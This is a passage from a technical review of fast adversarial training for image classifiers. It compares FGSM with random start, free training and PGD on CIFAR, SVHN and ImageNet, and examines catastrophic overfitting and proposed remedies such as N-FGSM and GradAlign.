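Wong and colleagues set out to explain why free-trained networks withstand PGD and FGSM-trained ones don't, even though both methods take full-budget steps. They attributed the difference to free training's warm start, which carries the perturbation over from the previous batch, whereas FGSM starts from zero.

"Fast is better than free" argues that there is little reason to think a perturbation built for one set of images is a good starting point for another. Perhaps any non-zero start would work. If so, a trainer could drop the replays, add random noise to each image and take a single FGSM step.

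In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), a reviewer of the free training paper objected that it neither justified the carried-over start nor tested it experimentally. Shafahi and colleagues explained in their published reply that, with this start, the first gradient on a new batch is computed at a partly random point near the clean image instead of at the clean image itself. They added that free training with m = 2 is similar to FGSM.

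An earlier version of single-step training with a random start had failed. Tramèr and colleagues moved each pixel up or down at random by half the perturbation budget, then by the other half along the gradient. Wong and colleagues instead draw the start uniformly from the whole budget and take a longer step. They compared the versions on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and trained each one ten times. The older version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy, and its results varied widely between runs. Changing only the start raised the average to 72.9%, and changing the step as well raised it to 86.2%, with a spread of less than one point. Lengthening the step without changing the start didn't help.

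### The algorithm

The FGSM-RS perturbation is

$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y))\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

where the recommended step size α is 1.25ε. For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw a random η for every pixel value.
2. Run the batch with η added forward and back to get the pixel gradient.
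3. Move each value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the total change to the budget.
4. Run the newly altered batch forward and back, and update the weights.
5. Discard the perturbation and draw the next batch.

Steps 2 and 4 take one pass each, so the random start adds no passes to plain FGSM training.

With a budget of 8/255, the step is 10/255. If the random start moves a pixel from 100 to 95 and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to 105. If the random start moves it to 101 instead, the step takes it to 111, and clipping brings it back to 108. About five pixels in eight end at the edge of the budget, and the rest end inside it. With a step of 16/255, every pixel would reach the edge wherever it started.

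### What the starting point changes

Wong and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, 30 epochs of training and a budget of 8/255. The attack was PGD-50 with ten random restarts, and each figure is an average over three runs:

| Start | Step size | Clean | Under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.00% |
| Zero, stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1% | 38.86% |
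| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.00% |
| Random, stopped early | 16/255 | 70.9% | 40.38% |

Almost all of the gain comes from starting at a nonzero perturbation. Random noise does slightly better than the previous batch's perturbation, which supports the guess that the carried-over pattern has no special value. The two rows with 0% show catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness during training. Stopping before the collapse preserves some robustness but lowers clean accuracy by about 15 points.

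Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts work because they expose the network to perturbations throughout the budget, not only at its edges. Their own table gives some reason to doubt this, because training still reached 42.37% robust accuracy with a perturbation carried over in steps of ε, which hardly ever takes values between zero and the edges of the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the idea by pushing every PGD perturbation out to the edges during training. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10 training.

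They argue that a random start helps mainly by shrinking the perturbation, so that a single gradient predicts the change in loss more accurately. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the root-mean-square change to a pixel is about 7/255, because some pixels don't reach the limit of the allowed perturbation. They therefore tried plain FGSM from a zero start with a step of 7/255. With early stopping in all cases, it reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for FGSM-RS and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the usual step of 8/255. At this perturbation budget, a smaller step apparently gives the same benefit as a random start.

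Because earlier FGSM-trained networks had seemed robust but weren't, Wong and colleagues also checked whether the robustness was real. On MNIST, they used mixed-integer programming, an exact method, to calculate the share of images that a small network classifies correctly under every perturbation within a budget of 0.1. The share was 96.8% with FGSM-RS training and 96.7% with PGD training. This calculation is too slow for CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for their robustness still comes from attacks.

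### The race to 45%

For their speed comparison, Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast and cheap training. The first is a cyclic learning rate. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, rises linearly from zero to a maximum and then falls back to zero. This lets ordinary networks train in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. The second is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does many of the calculations with lower-precision numbers that newer graphics cards process faster.

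They gave both techniques to all three training methods, tuned each method's maximum learning rate separately, and looked for the shortest run that reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The number of weight updates below follows from their batch size of 128:

| Training | Epochs | Passes per image | Weight updates | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 80 | about 3,900 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 80 | about 31,300 | 17.4 |
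| FGSM-RS | 15 | 30 | about 5,900 | 6.3 |

Free training's 80 epochs count every replay separately, so the network went through the dataset only ten times, training on each image eight times in a row. PGD-7 training also needed to go through the dataset ten times, with eight forward-backward passes per image each time. Free training made eight times as many weight updates with the same number of passes, but reached 45% no sooner. The extra updates were supposed to be its advantage, but they seem to have helped very little here.

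Wong and colleagues attribute this to the cyclic schedule, which helped free training much less than it helped the others. The maximum learning rate was 0.2 for PGD-7 and FGSM-RS but only 0.04 for free training. This is probably because free training makes eight updates in a row on the same images. These push the weights in similar directions, so together they act like one much larger update. A high learning rate would then make training unstable, and a low one removes most of the schedule's benefit.

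The choice of 45% matters too. Earlier papers had reached about that level, so it was a natural target, but it suits FGSM-RS. With longer runs of the same kind, the methods compare like this:

| Training | Epochs | Clean | Under PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 30 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 40 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

FGSM-RS matches free training's robustness in less time, and its clean accuracy is more than five points higher. It is less robust than PGD-7 and would not have reached a target of 50% robust accuracy in these experiments.

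Wong and colleagues nevertheless called FGSM-RS as effective as PGD training, partly because they compared it with a weak baseline, the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a PGD-trained network reached 56.8% under PGD-10 shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. They used the test images to pick the best checkpoint, which inflates the higher figure a little, but most of the eight-point difference must be real.

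### How much of the speed-up comes from the attack?

The comparison that attracted attention was six minutes for FGSM-RS against 10 hours for free training and 80 hours for PGD-7. Most of that difference comes from faster training techniques, not the change of attack. On the hardware Wong and colleagues used, the original PGD-7 code took 4,966 minutes, while PGD-7 with the fast techniques reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, a 284-fold speedup with the same number of attack steps. Cutting the epochs from 205 to 10 accounts for a factor of about 20, and a smaller network with mixed precision accounts for the remaining 14. Replacing PGD-7 with FGSM-RS makes training only another 2.8 times faster.

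The same changes made free training 39 times faster. Each epoch ran about 15 times faster, similar to the speedup for the other methods, but the number of epochs fell only from 205 to 80.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, provide a cleaner separation, because they kept the network and the graphics card the same. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without the two fast techniques and attacked it with PGD-100:

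| Training | Standard schedule | Cyclic schedule and mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 51.1% in 430 minutes | 50.3% in 62 minutes |
| FGSM-RS | 46.3% in 82 minutes | 45.3% in 12 minutes |

The fast techniques make either method about seven times faster and lower robust accuracy by about one point. The weaker attack makes training about five times faster under either schedule but lowers robust accuracy by about five points. Someone who wants to save time should therefore shorten the schedule first and weaken the attack only if that isn't enough.

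A second attack step is also fairly worthwhile. With the standard schedule, it raised the single-step method's robust accuracy from 46.3% to 49.9% and its training time from 82 to 127 minutes.

For FGSM-RS, though, a short schedule not only saves time but also works as a form of early stopping, because it ends training before robust accuracy can fall far. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM-RS 25 times on a longer, 100-epoch schedule with stepwise drops in the learning rate, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. Rice and colleagues had to reduce the step size from 10/255 to 7/255 to get through a long run, and robust accuracy still gradually fell from 46.3% to 40.2%. With a cyclic schedule of 50 epochs, it finished at 46.8%.

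### A wider network and harder images

The race favoured short schedules, so it's fair to ask how free training does with the longer one its inventors recommended. Li and colleagues gave it 25 rounds through the images with m = 8, the equivalent of 200 ordinary epochs, and gave FGSM-RS its usual 30 epochs. They used a wide 34-layer network for the two CIFAR collections and a 50-layer network for Tiny-ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 throughout:

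| Images | Training | Clean | Under PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 85.3% | 54.1% | 998 |
| CIFAR-10 | Free | 85.9% | 46.1% | 359 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM-RS | 85.2% | 46.4% | 82 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD-10 | 61.9% | 26.6% | 1,014 |
| CIFAR-100 | Free | 62.1% | 25.4% | 363 |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM-RS | 55.7% | 27.5% | 104 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-10 | 45.3% | 21.6% | 2,100 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Free | 34.8% | 14.3% | 744 |
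| Tiny-ImageNet | FGSM-RS | 48.3% | 20.0% | 195 |

On CIFAR-10, the longer schedule removes free training's disadvantage in clean accuracy but takes over four times as long as FGSM-RS. On CIFAR-100, free training is the better choice if clean accuracy matters most. Free training's poor result on Tiny-ImageNet is harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues kept their CIFAR settings, which may not have been suitable there.

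### ImageNet in 12 hours

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on four RTX 2080 Ti cards and compared it with free training at m = 4, its best replay count there:

| Budget | Training | Clean | Under PGD-50 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | FGSM-RS | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | FGSM-RS | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

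The two methods reach about the same robust accuracy, and FGSM-RS takes less than a quarter of the time. But free training has higher clean accuracy, by 3.5 points at the smaller perturbation budget and 5 points at the larger one. Many users would consider that worth an extra 40 hours of training, since they train a network once and may use it for years.

The time difference has three sources, and their timings make it possible to estimate each one:

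- **Fewer passes.** Free training ran for 92 epochs of one pass each, and FGSM-RS for 15 epochs of two passes each. Going from 92 passes to 30 makes training about three times faster.
- **Mixed precision.** The 12-hour run used it and the 52-hour run didn't. With mixed precision, free training would take 38.8 hours. Without it, FGSM-RS would take 14.6.
- **Image resizing.** FGSM-RS spent six epochs on small images, six on medium ones and three on full-sized ones. An epoch on medium images took 66 minutes without mixed precision, almost exactly twice as long as a free training epoch, as two passes on images of equal size should. Fifteen such epochs would take 16.5 hours instead of 14.6, so resizing saved only about a tenth of the time.

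Most of the saving therefore comes from making fewer passes, which depends on the schedule as well as the attack. Wong and colleagues also tried free training with the whole fast recipe, using three replays and a perturbation budget of 4/255. It reached 27.8% robust accuracy, compared with 30.2% for FGSM-RS with the same compute. They caution that they didn't tune the recipe for free training, which might do better with more epochs. They also didn't run FGSM-RS for as long as the 92-pass version of free training, so it is unclear whether that version's higher clean accuracy comes from the method or from the extra passes.

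The random start seems to contribute nothing on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the fast recipe with plain FGSM from a zero start. At 4/255, it reached 56.9% clean accuracy and 30.6% under PGD-50, while their FGSM-RS network reached 55.3% and 27.8%. At 6/255, plain FGSM had 20.6% robust accuracy, while FGSM-RS collapsed to 0.1%. They trained each network only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, plain FGSM needed only a fast schedule and a fairly small perturbation budget to work on ImageNet.

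### What "free" measures

FGSM-RS reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 30 passes per image, while free training needed 80. A weight update in free training takes no more computation than one in ordinary training, and an update in FGSM-RS takes twice as much. But FGSM-RS needed fewer updates, and someone paying for graphics cards cares about the total computation needed to reach a given robust accuracy.

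This second measure should include failed runs. When Chen and colleagues trained FGSM-RS ten times with the standard schedule, the best run reached 46.3%, but the average was 42.1% because many runs failed. A trainer can detect a collapse with little computation by running a short PGD attack on one batch of training images. At the speeds in the comparison of time to reach 45%, FGSM-RS could finish two runs before free training finished one. That advantage depends on the short schedule. When Pan and Yao trained with both methods for 100 epochs, the methods took about the same time and had similar average accuracy under AutoAttack, but FGSM-RS varied far more between runs.

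## Why do cheap methods suddenly lose their robustness, and does free training lose it too?

Low-compute adversarial training fails suddenly when the network's loss surface curves so sharply that one large gradient step no longer finds the perturbations that fool the network. Training then continues on harmless perturbations, and the network loses its robustness to attacks that take more steps. Free training can collapse in the same way, although it works at somewhat larger perturbation budgets than FGSM-RS. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, free training remained effective up to a budget of 10/255 and began to fail at 12/255.

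Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike in robust overfitting, the network overfits to the attack used in training rather than to the images, so its robust accuracy falls to nearly zero even on the training images.

### One collapse in detail

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. For more than 20 epochs, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than the loss under FGSM, so FGSM's single step was nearly as effective as PGD's multiple steps. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Robustness would therefore have appeared to double if it had been measured only with FGSM, the attack used in training.

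Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated this kind of training and saved the network every 25 to 100 batches instead of once per epoch. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs, and the steep part lasted only 75 batches. Over one 100-batch interval, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

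On this finer timeline, Pan also measured the cosine similarity between the direction of the training attack and the direction PGD would have taken. The similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy fell only after that. This order supports the view that the weakening attack causes the loss of robustness, rather than the reverse.

The images became vulnerable at different times. Of the images that the network had classified robustly at first, 16% became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class tended to have only a small lead over the next one. In a second run, images became vulnerable in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

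### When one step is enough

FGSM relies on a linear estimate of how the loss changes:

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\cdot\delta$$

FGSM makes the last term as large as the budget allows. The estimate is exact if the gradient is constant within the budget, a property called local linearity. But FGSM needs only that no component of the gradient changes sign within that budget.

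Suppose instead that a pixel has value 100, and the loss rises until the pixel reaches 103, then falls, ending lower at 108 than it was at 100. FGSM computes a positive gradient at 100 and jumps to 108, past the peak. PGD with steps of 2 ends up close to 103. A network with many such peaks looks robust to FGSM, although harmful perturbations exist well inside the budget.

To measure local linearity, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compare the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

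$$\text{gradient alignment}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$$

The alignment is 1 if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget, and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In the run above, it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch of the collapse, and the similarity between FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped with it.

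This measurement alone doesn't show that the bending causes the collapse. GradAlign provides stronger evidence. It adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low alignment, and with that term, FGSM training didn't collapse even over 200 epochs.

### A single filter can be enough

To find out what bends the loss surface, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network small enough to inspect, with one layer of four filters. Each filter slides over the image and computes a weighted sum of each 3 by 3 patch, and the network sets negative sums to zero. At ε = 10/255, this network collapsed around epoch 6, so the failure doesn't require a deep network or millions of weights.

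After the collapse, one of the four filters resembled a Laplace filter, which compares a pixel with its neighbours and so amplifies fine-grained noise. On clean images, most of its sums were negative and so contributed nothing. Adding a little random noise made nearly half of them positive. The gradient passes only through positive sums, so the gradient at a slightly noisy image was poorly aligned with the gradient at the clean one. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse.

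The small network also helps explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that a one-layer network with random initial weights, and enough filters and patches, has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5. Their 18-layer network started with an alignment of 0.85. FGSM is therefore a good attack early in training and stops being one only after the weights have changed.

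Attempts to identify particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks failed, so the Laplace filter is an example of how a network can become nonlinear, not a general explanation.

### What the random start does

The random start in FGSM-RS lets single-step training tolerate larger perturbations but does not prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation only from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. At 16/255 with early stopping, FGSM-RS reached only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10 training.

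Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed every pixel's perturbation to an edge of the budget, and PGD training worked just as well. This counts against the idea that random starts help by making perturbations more varied. Several gradient steps still chose which edge each pixel went to, and that seems to be what matters.

They argue instead that a random start helps by shortening the perturbation. For an image with d pixel values and a step of size α between 0 and 2ε, they prove that

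$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[\|\delta\|_2\big]\ \le\ \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

where ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length. The bound is nearly exact for images, because they have so many pixel values. An FGSM perturbation has length √d · ε, and the formula never gives more than that:

| Step size α | Length divided by √d, for any ε | The same at ε = 8/255 |
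|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.82ε | 6.5/255 |
| 1.25ε (recommended) | 0.89ε | 7.1/255 |
| 2ε | ε | 8/255 |

A shorter perturbation helps because the error of a linear estimate of the loss grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length. That rule assumes a smooth loss, which these networks don't have, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested the effect of length directly. They set different fractions of an FGSM perturbation to zero, which shortens it but leaves its largest pixel change at ε. The linear estimate was much more accurate for the shorter perturbations.

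This explains why FGSM-RS collapses with a step of 2ε, which makes its perturbations as long as plain FGSM's. It also explains why plain FGSM with a slightly shorter step does about as well as FGSM-RS. But a shorter step searches only part of the budget, so it can't produce the largest perturbations the network will face.

Perturbation length doesn't fully explain the collapse, though. N-FGSM, a later remedy, adds noise and a gradient step without clipping the result. In tests at 8/255 with a step of 10/255, noise of up to 4/255 led to a collapse, while noise of up to 8/255 gave 49.7% robust accuracy. The larger noise prevented the collapse even though it made the perturbations longer. Perhaps training at many noisy points around each image helps keep the loss surface smooth, in which case randomness would explain part of the benefit.

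The random start also doesn't help everywhere. In the single ImageNet run at 6/255 where FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM didn't, the collapse came after only about three epochs.

### Does free training collapse too?

Free training also loses its robustness at larger perturbation budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used free training with m = 8 on 18-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and attacked each network at the budget used to train it. Accuracy under PGD-50 was 45.9% at 8/255, but 0.0% in all five runs at 16/255, where PGD-10 training still reached 33.2%.

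Later tests, with three runs per setting, show where the limit lies. They included SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos with one class per digit. The first five columns of figures give the robust accuracy of free training under PGD-50, and the last gives the smallest budget tested at which FGSM-RS fell below 1%.

| Images and network | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | FGSM-RS fails at |
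|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer | 53.2% | 46.0% | 39.9% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 10/255 |
| CIFAR-10, wide 28-layer | 53.8% | 44.9% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer | 29.4% | 24.3% | 20.6% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100, wide 28-layer | 29.7% | 24.4% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8/255 |
| SVHN, 18-layer | 59.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 6/255 |
| SVHN, wide 28-layer | 54.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | 6/255 |

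Free training tolerates a larger budget than FGSM-RS in every row, usually by one or two of the steps tested. Wide networks fail at smaller budgets than the 18-layer network on both CIFAR datasets. The limit for FGSM-RS also depends on the training settings, since Li and colleagues trained a wide 34-layer network with it at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and the network stayed robust.

Free training usually doesn't weaken gradually before it fails. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it is between five and six points less robust than PGD-10 training at every budget tested from 2/255 to 10/255. At 12/255, it averages 23.0% with a standard deviation of 16.3 points, which is what two runs at about 34.5% and one at zero would produce. Those two runs would be about as far behind PGD-10 training as at the smaller budgets. The wide network may be an exception at 10/255, where it averages 31.9% with a standard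 deviation of only 5.5 points, so some runs had probably weakened without collapsing completely.

A collapsed network isn't robust at smaller budgets either. Free training at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 produced networks with 0.0% accuracy even against attacks limited to 8/255. Someone who trains with a larger budget than they need, as a safety margin, could end up with no protection.

On SVHN, free training can also fail by producing a network that gives every image the same label, which is right 18.5% of the time. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at 8/255, free training averaged 43.2% robust accuracy and 75.3% clean accuracy, with very large spreads, which is consistent with four successful runs and one such failure. At 12/255, all five networks failed this way. No perturbation can change such a network's output, so its robust accuracy really is 18.5%, but the network is useless as a classifier.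 It isn't clear why free training succeeded more often at 8/255 in these runs than in the later tests.

At the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, free training looks safer than FGSM-RS. In benchmark results Pan reports for 100-epoch training, free training's accuracy under AutoAttack varied by 0.2 points between runs, compared with 5.3 points for FGSM-RS.

### Why replay only delays the collapse

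With m = 8, free training takes up to seven gradient steps fitted to each image, but that doesn't necessarily make it as safe as PGD-7 training. Each step has the full size ε, so repeating it doesn't make the search any finer.

In the earlier example, the loss peaks when the pixel reaches 103. Free training moves the pixel from 100 to 108, computes a negative gradient there, moves it back to 100, and repeats, so it never tries 103 no matter how many replays it runs. If the loss surface bends within a distance smaller than ε, more replays can't fully make up for steps that are too large.

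PGD-2 training attacks each example with two steps of half the budget each, keeping the network's weights fixed during the attack. With the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, it kept 38.1% robust accuracy at 12/255, with hardly any variation between runs. Free training, which takes seven larger steps, had already begun to fail at that budget. PGD-2 training also began to collapse, but only at 14/255.

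The changing weights probably matter less. In Shafahi and colleagues' algorithm, each attack step is only one weight update out of date. Since the steep part of the collapse in Pan's FGSM runs took about 75 updates, this delay shouldn't weaken the attack much.

Free training may stay robust longer than FGSM-RS partly because its perturbations are short. If gradient signs changed at random from one step to the next, the perturbation would be -ε at a third of the pixels, 0 at a third and ε at a third. Its length would be about 0.82√d · ε, slightly less than for FGSM-RS. The learning rate may also matter. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, it peaked at 0.04 for free training and 0.3 for the other methods. Smaller updates may make it harder for the loss surface to become curved quickly. The experiments don't separate these effects.

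### Does the network lose features that classes share?

Local linearity describes how the attack fails, but not why training produces a network on which it fails. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) examines the features the network uses. Some features are common to several classes, as wheels are to cars and trucks. These features help to rule out the other classes, but they also raise the score of a wrong class that shares them. A network that already fits its attacked training images well can therefore lower its loss further by abandoning these features.

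To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculate how much each feature in the last layer contributes to a class's score on attacked images of that class. They compare these contributions between every pair of classes and add up the positive similarities. In multi-step training on CIFAR-10, the total was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse. They conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of catastrophic overfitting.

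The drop looks more like a symptom than a cause. Multi-step training lost nearly two thirds of its total but only about five points of robust accuracy (47.8% to 42.5%), so losing shared features can't by itself explain a fall to zero. Networks with ordinary training, which never had any robustness to lose, also have much lower totals than adversarially trained ones, though the comparison isn't exact because Wei and colleagues used clean images for the ordinary networks. A low total therefore seems to accompany a lack of robustness, whether the robustness was lost or never there. Wei and colleagues also measured single-step training at only three points in training, so their results don't show whether the features disappeared before or after the attack failed.

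### Does the perturbation give away the answer?

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the network links a particular pattern, the trigger, to a particular class. Zhao and colleagues argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for the correct class, and that the network learns to use it. This develops the idea of label leaking, proposed by Kurakin and colleagues in 2016.

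They tested the idea at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. During FGSM-RS training, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty when an image's perturbation came close to its class average. The penalty prevented the collapse and raised the final network's accuracy under PGD-50 from 0.0% to 21.0%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 80.8% to 73.3%. It also worked on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

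The FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. If the single-step attack had merely stopped working, the two accuracies should be close, so the perturbation must have added useful information. A trigger would explain this. The effect doesn't appear every time, since the collapsed FGSM-RS network of Zhao and colleagues had an accuracy of 76.6% under FGSM and 80.8% on clean images.

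The penalty is weaker evidence than it seems. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse at 8/255 with two other penalties, one on the size of the gradient and one on how much the gradient changes between the clean image and the FGSM example. Neither uses class averages, so a penalty can work without removing a trigger.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' measurements also fit their account poorly. After the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped completely, whereas a trigger should differ between classes. They reply that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation. Perturbations within one class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, which is unexpected if FGSM perturbations share a class pattern. They suggest that this is because PGD finds more meaningful directions.

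### Do the weights drift into the collapse?

Pan offers a different explanation, in which training doesn't push the network into the collapsed state so much as fail to keep it out. Alongside the current weights w, Pan stored a running average of recent weights, w̄. While the current weights collapsed, the averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. This made it possible to examine the path from one to the other:

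$$w(a)=\bar w+a\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le a\le 1$$

Pan interpolated between the averaged weights (a = 0) and the current weights (a = 1) for 12 pairs saved around the collapse, and recomputed the training attack at each point. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. For the pairs saved after the collapse, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robustness, mostly in the last 40% of the path.

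Random differences between batches can push the weights sideways, and Pan concludes that the training objective does almost nothing to push them back. This suggests resetting the weights to their average as a remedy when robustness drops.

The measurement is convincing evidence that a robust network and a collapsed one can be close together and have similar training losses. It is weaker evidence that the network drifts into collapse by chance. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse, which suggests that training rewarded the change.

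The loss function may account for some of the disagreement. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the ten classes. With this smoothing, a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.4, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change is therefore roughly a sixth of the gap between these two losses, which is small but not negligible.

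Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent direction, so the average eventually follows the weights and resetting to it doesn't fix the training. But the paths in the experiment come from plain FGSM training. A persistent direction fits better with a network that gains something by defeating the single-step attack, an explanation supported by both the backdoor account and the older work on gradient masking. Random drift may better describe the methods with extra penalties that Pan's remedy is designed for.

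The two accounts from 2026 also differ on where in the network the change happens. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks have some unusually extreme weights, and that penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. Pan restored the blocks of weights that had changed most to their earlier values, but accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This suggests that the damage is spread widely in deep networks. The results don't strictly conflict, because a few extreme weights could be scattered across many blocks, and Zhao and colleagues used twice the budget.

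They agree more on how easily a network can leave the collapsed state. Zhao and colleagues interrupted collapsed FGSM-RS runs for one epoch of training on clean images. When they retrained all the layers, adversarial training was stable again afterwards in all three runs, although they warn that the collapse tends to return. We would expect this recovery if the robust and collapsed networks are as close together as Pan's paths suggest.

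### The end state is gradient masking

The collapse causes the same gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues found after earlier one-step training. The network is then in effect training on harmless images, which explains why clean accuracy rises.

This can also mislead anyone who checks robustness with a short attack. When Pan tested networks using PGD-3 with steps of 2/255, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% during the collapse, but PGD-10 broke the same networks. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, so the attack is already weak, and the bent loss surface weakens it further.

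A ten-step attack was enough to reveal the collapse in plain FGSM training, but it can miss the collapse in other networks. Pan also trained networks with a stronger single-step method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of the four runs without the reset collapsed, and those networks scored about 25% under PGD-50 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images stayed at 59% until the end of training, so regular checks with a ten-step attack would have missed the failure.

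## How can the collapse be prevented, and at what cost?

Several changes to single-step training prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Adding more random noise takes the least computation, since it needs no extra passes through the network. Fewer remedies work at 16/255, and those that do lose a lot of clean accuracy. None is proven to prevent the collapse, so the evidence for each is limited to the budgets, images and networks it has been tested on.

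The natural yardstick for cost is FGSM-RS, which takes two forward-backward passes per weight update.

### More noise and no clipping

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022, doubles the noise of FGSM-RS and leaves out the clipping:

$$\delta=\eta+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-2\varepsilon,\,2\varepsilon)$$

With a budget of 8/255, the noise might move a pixel from 100 to 112, and a positive gradient then moves it to 120. FGSM-RS would have limited it to 108. About half of pixel values end up outside the budget, some by as much as 16 pixel levels. The network therefore trains on larger changes than it will face in testing. This lowers clean accuracy but requires no extra passes or memory.

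Teymourian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network this way on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and it never collapsed. At 16/255, its accuracy was 29.2% under PGD-10 and 61.2% on clean images.

N-FGSM failed on PathMNIST, a collection of small microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes, where it left only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Halving the gradient step raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.8% to 37.1%, but the same change on CIFAR-10 lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8%. The standard settings therefore may not work on a new dataset.

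### GradAlign: penalising a bent loss surface

GradAlign, the penalty that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds to the training loss a term for how far gradient alignment falls short of 1:

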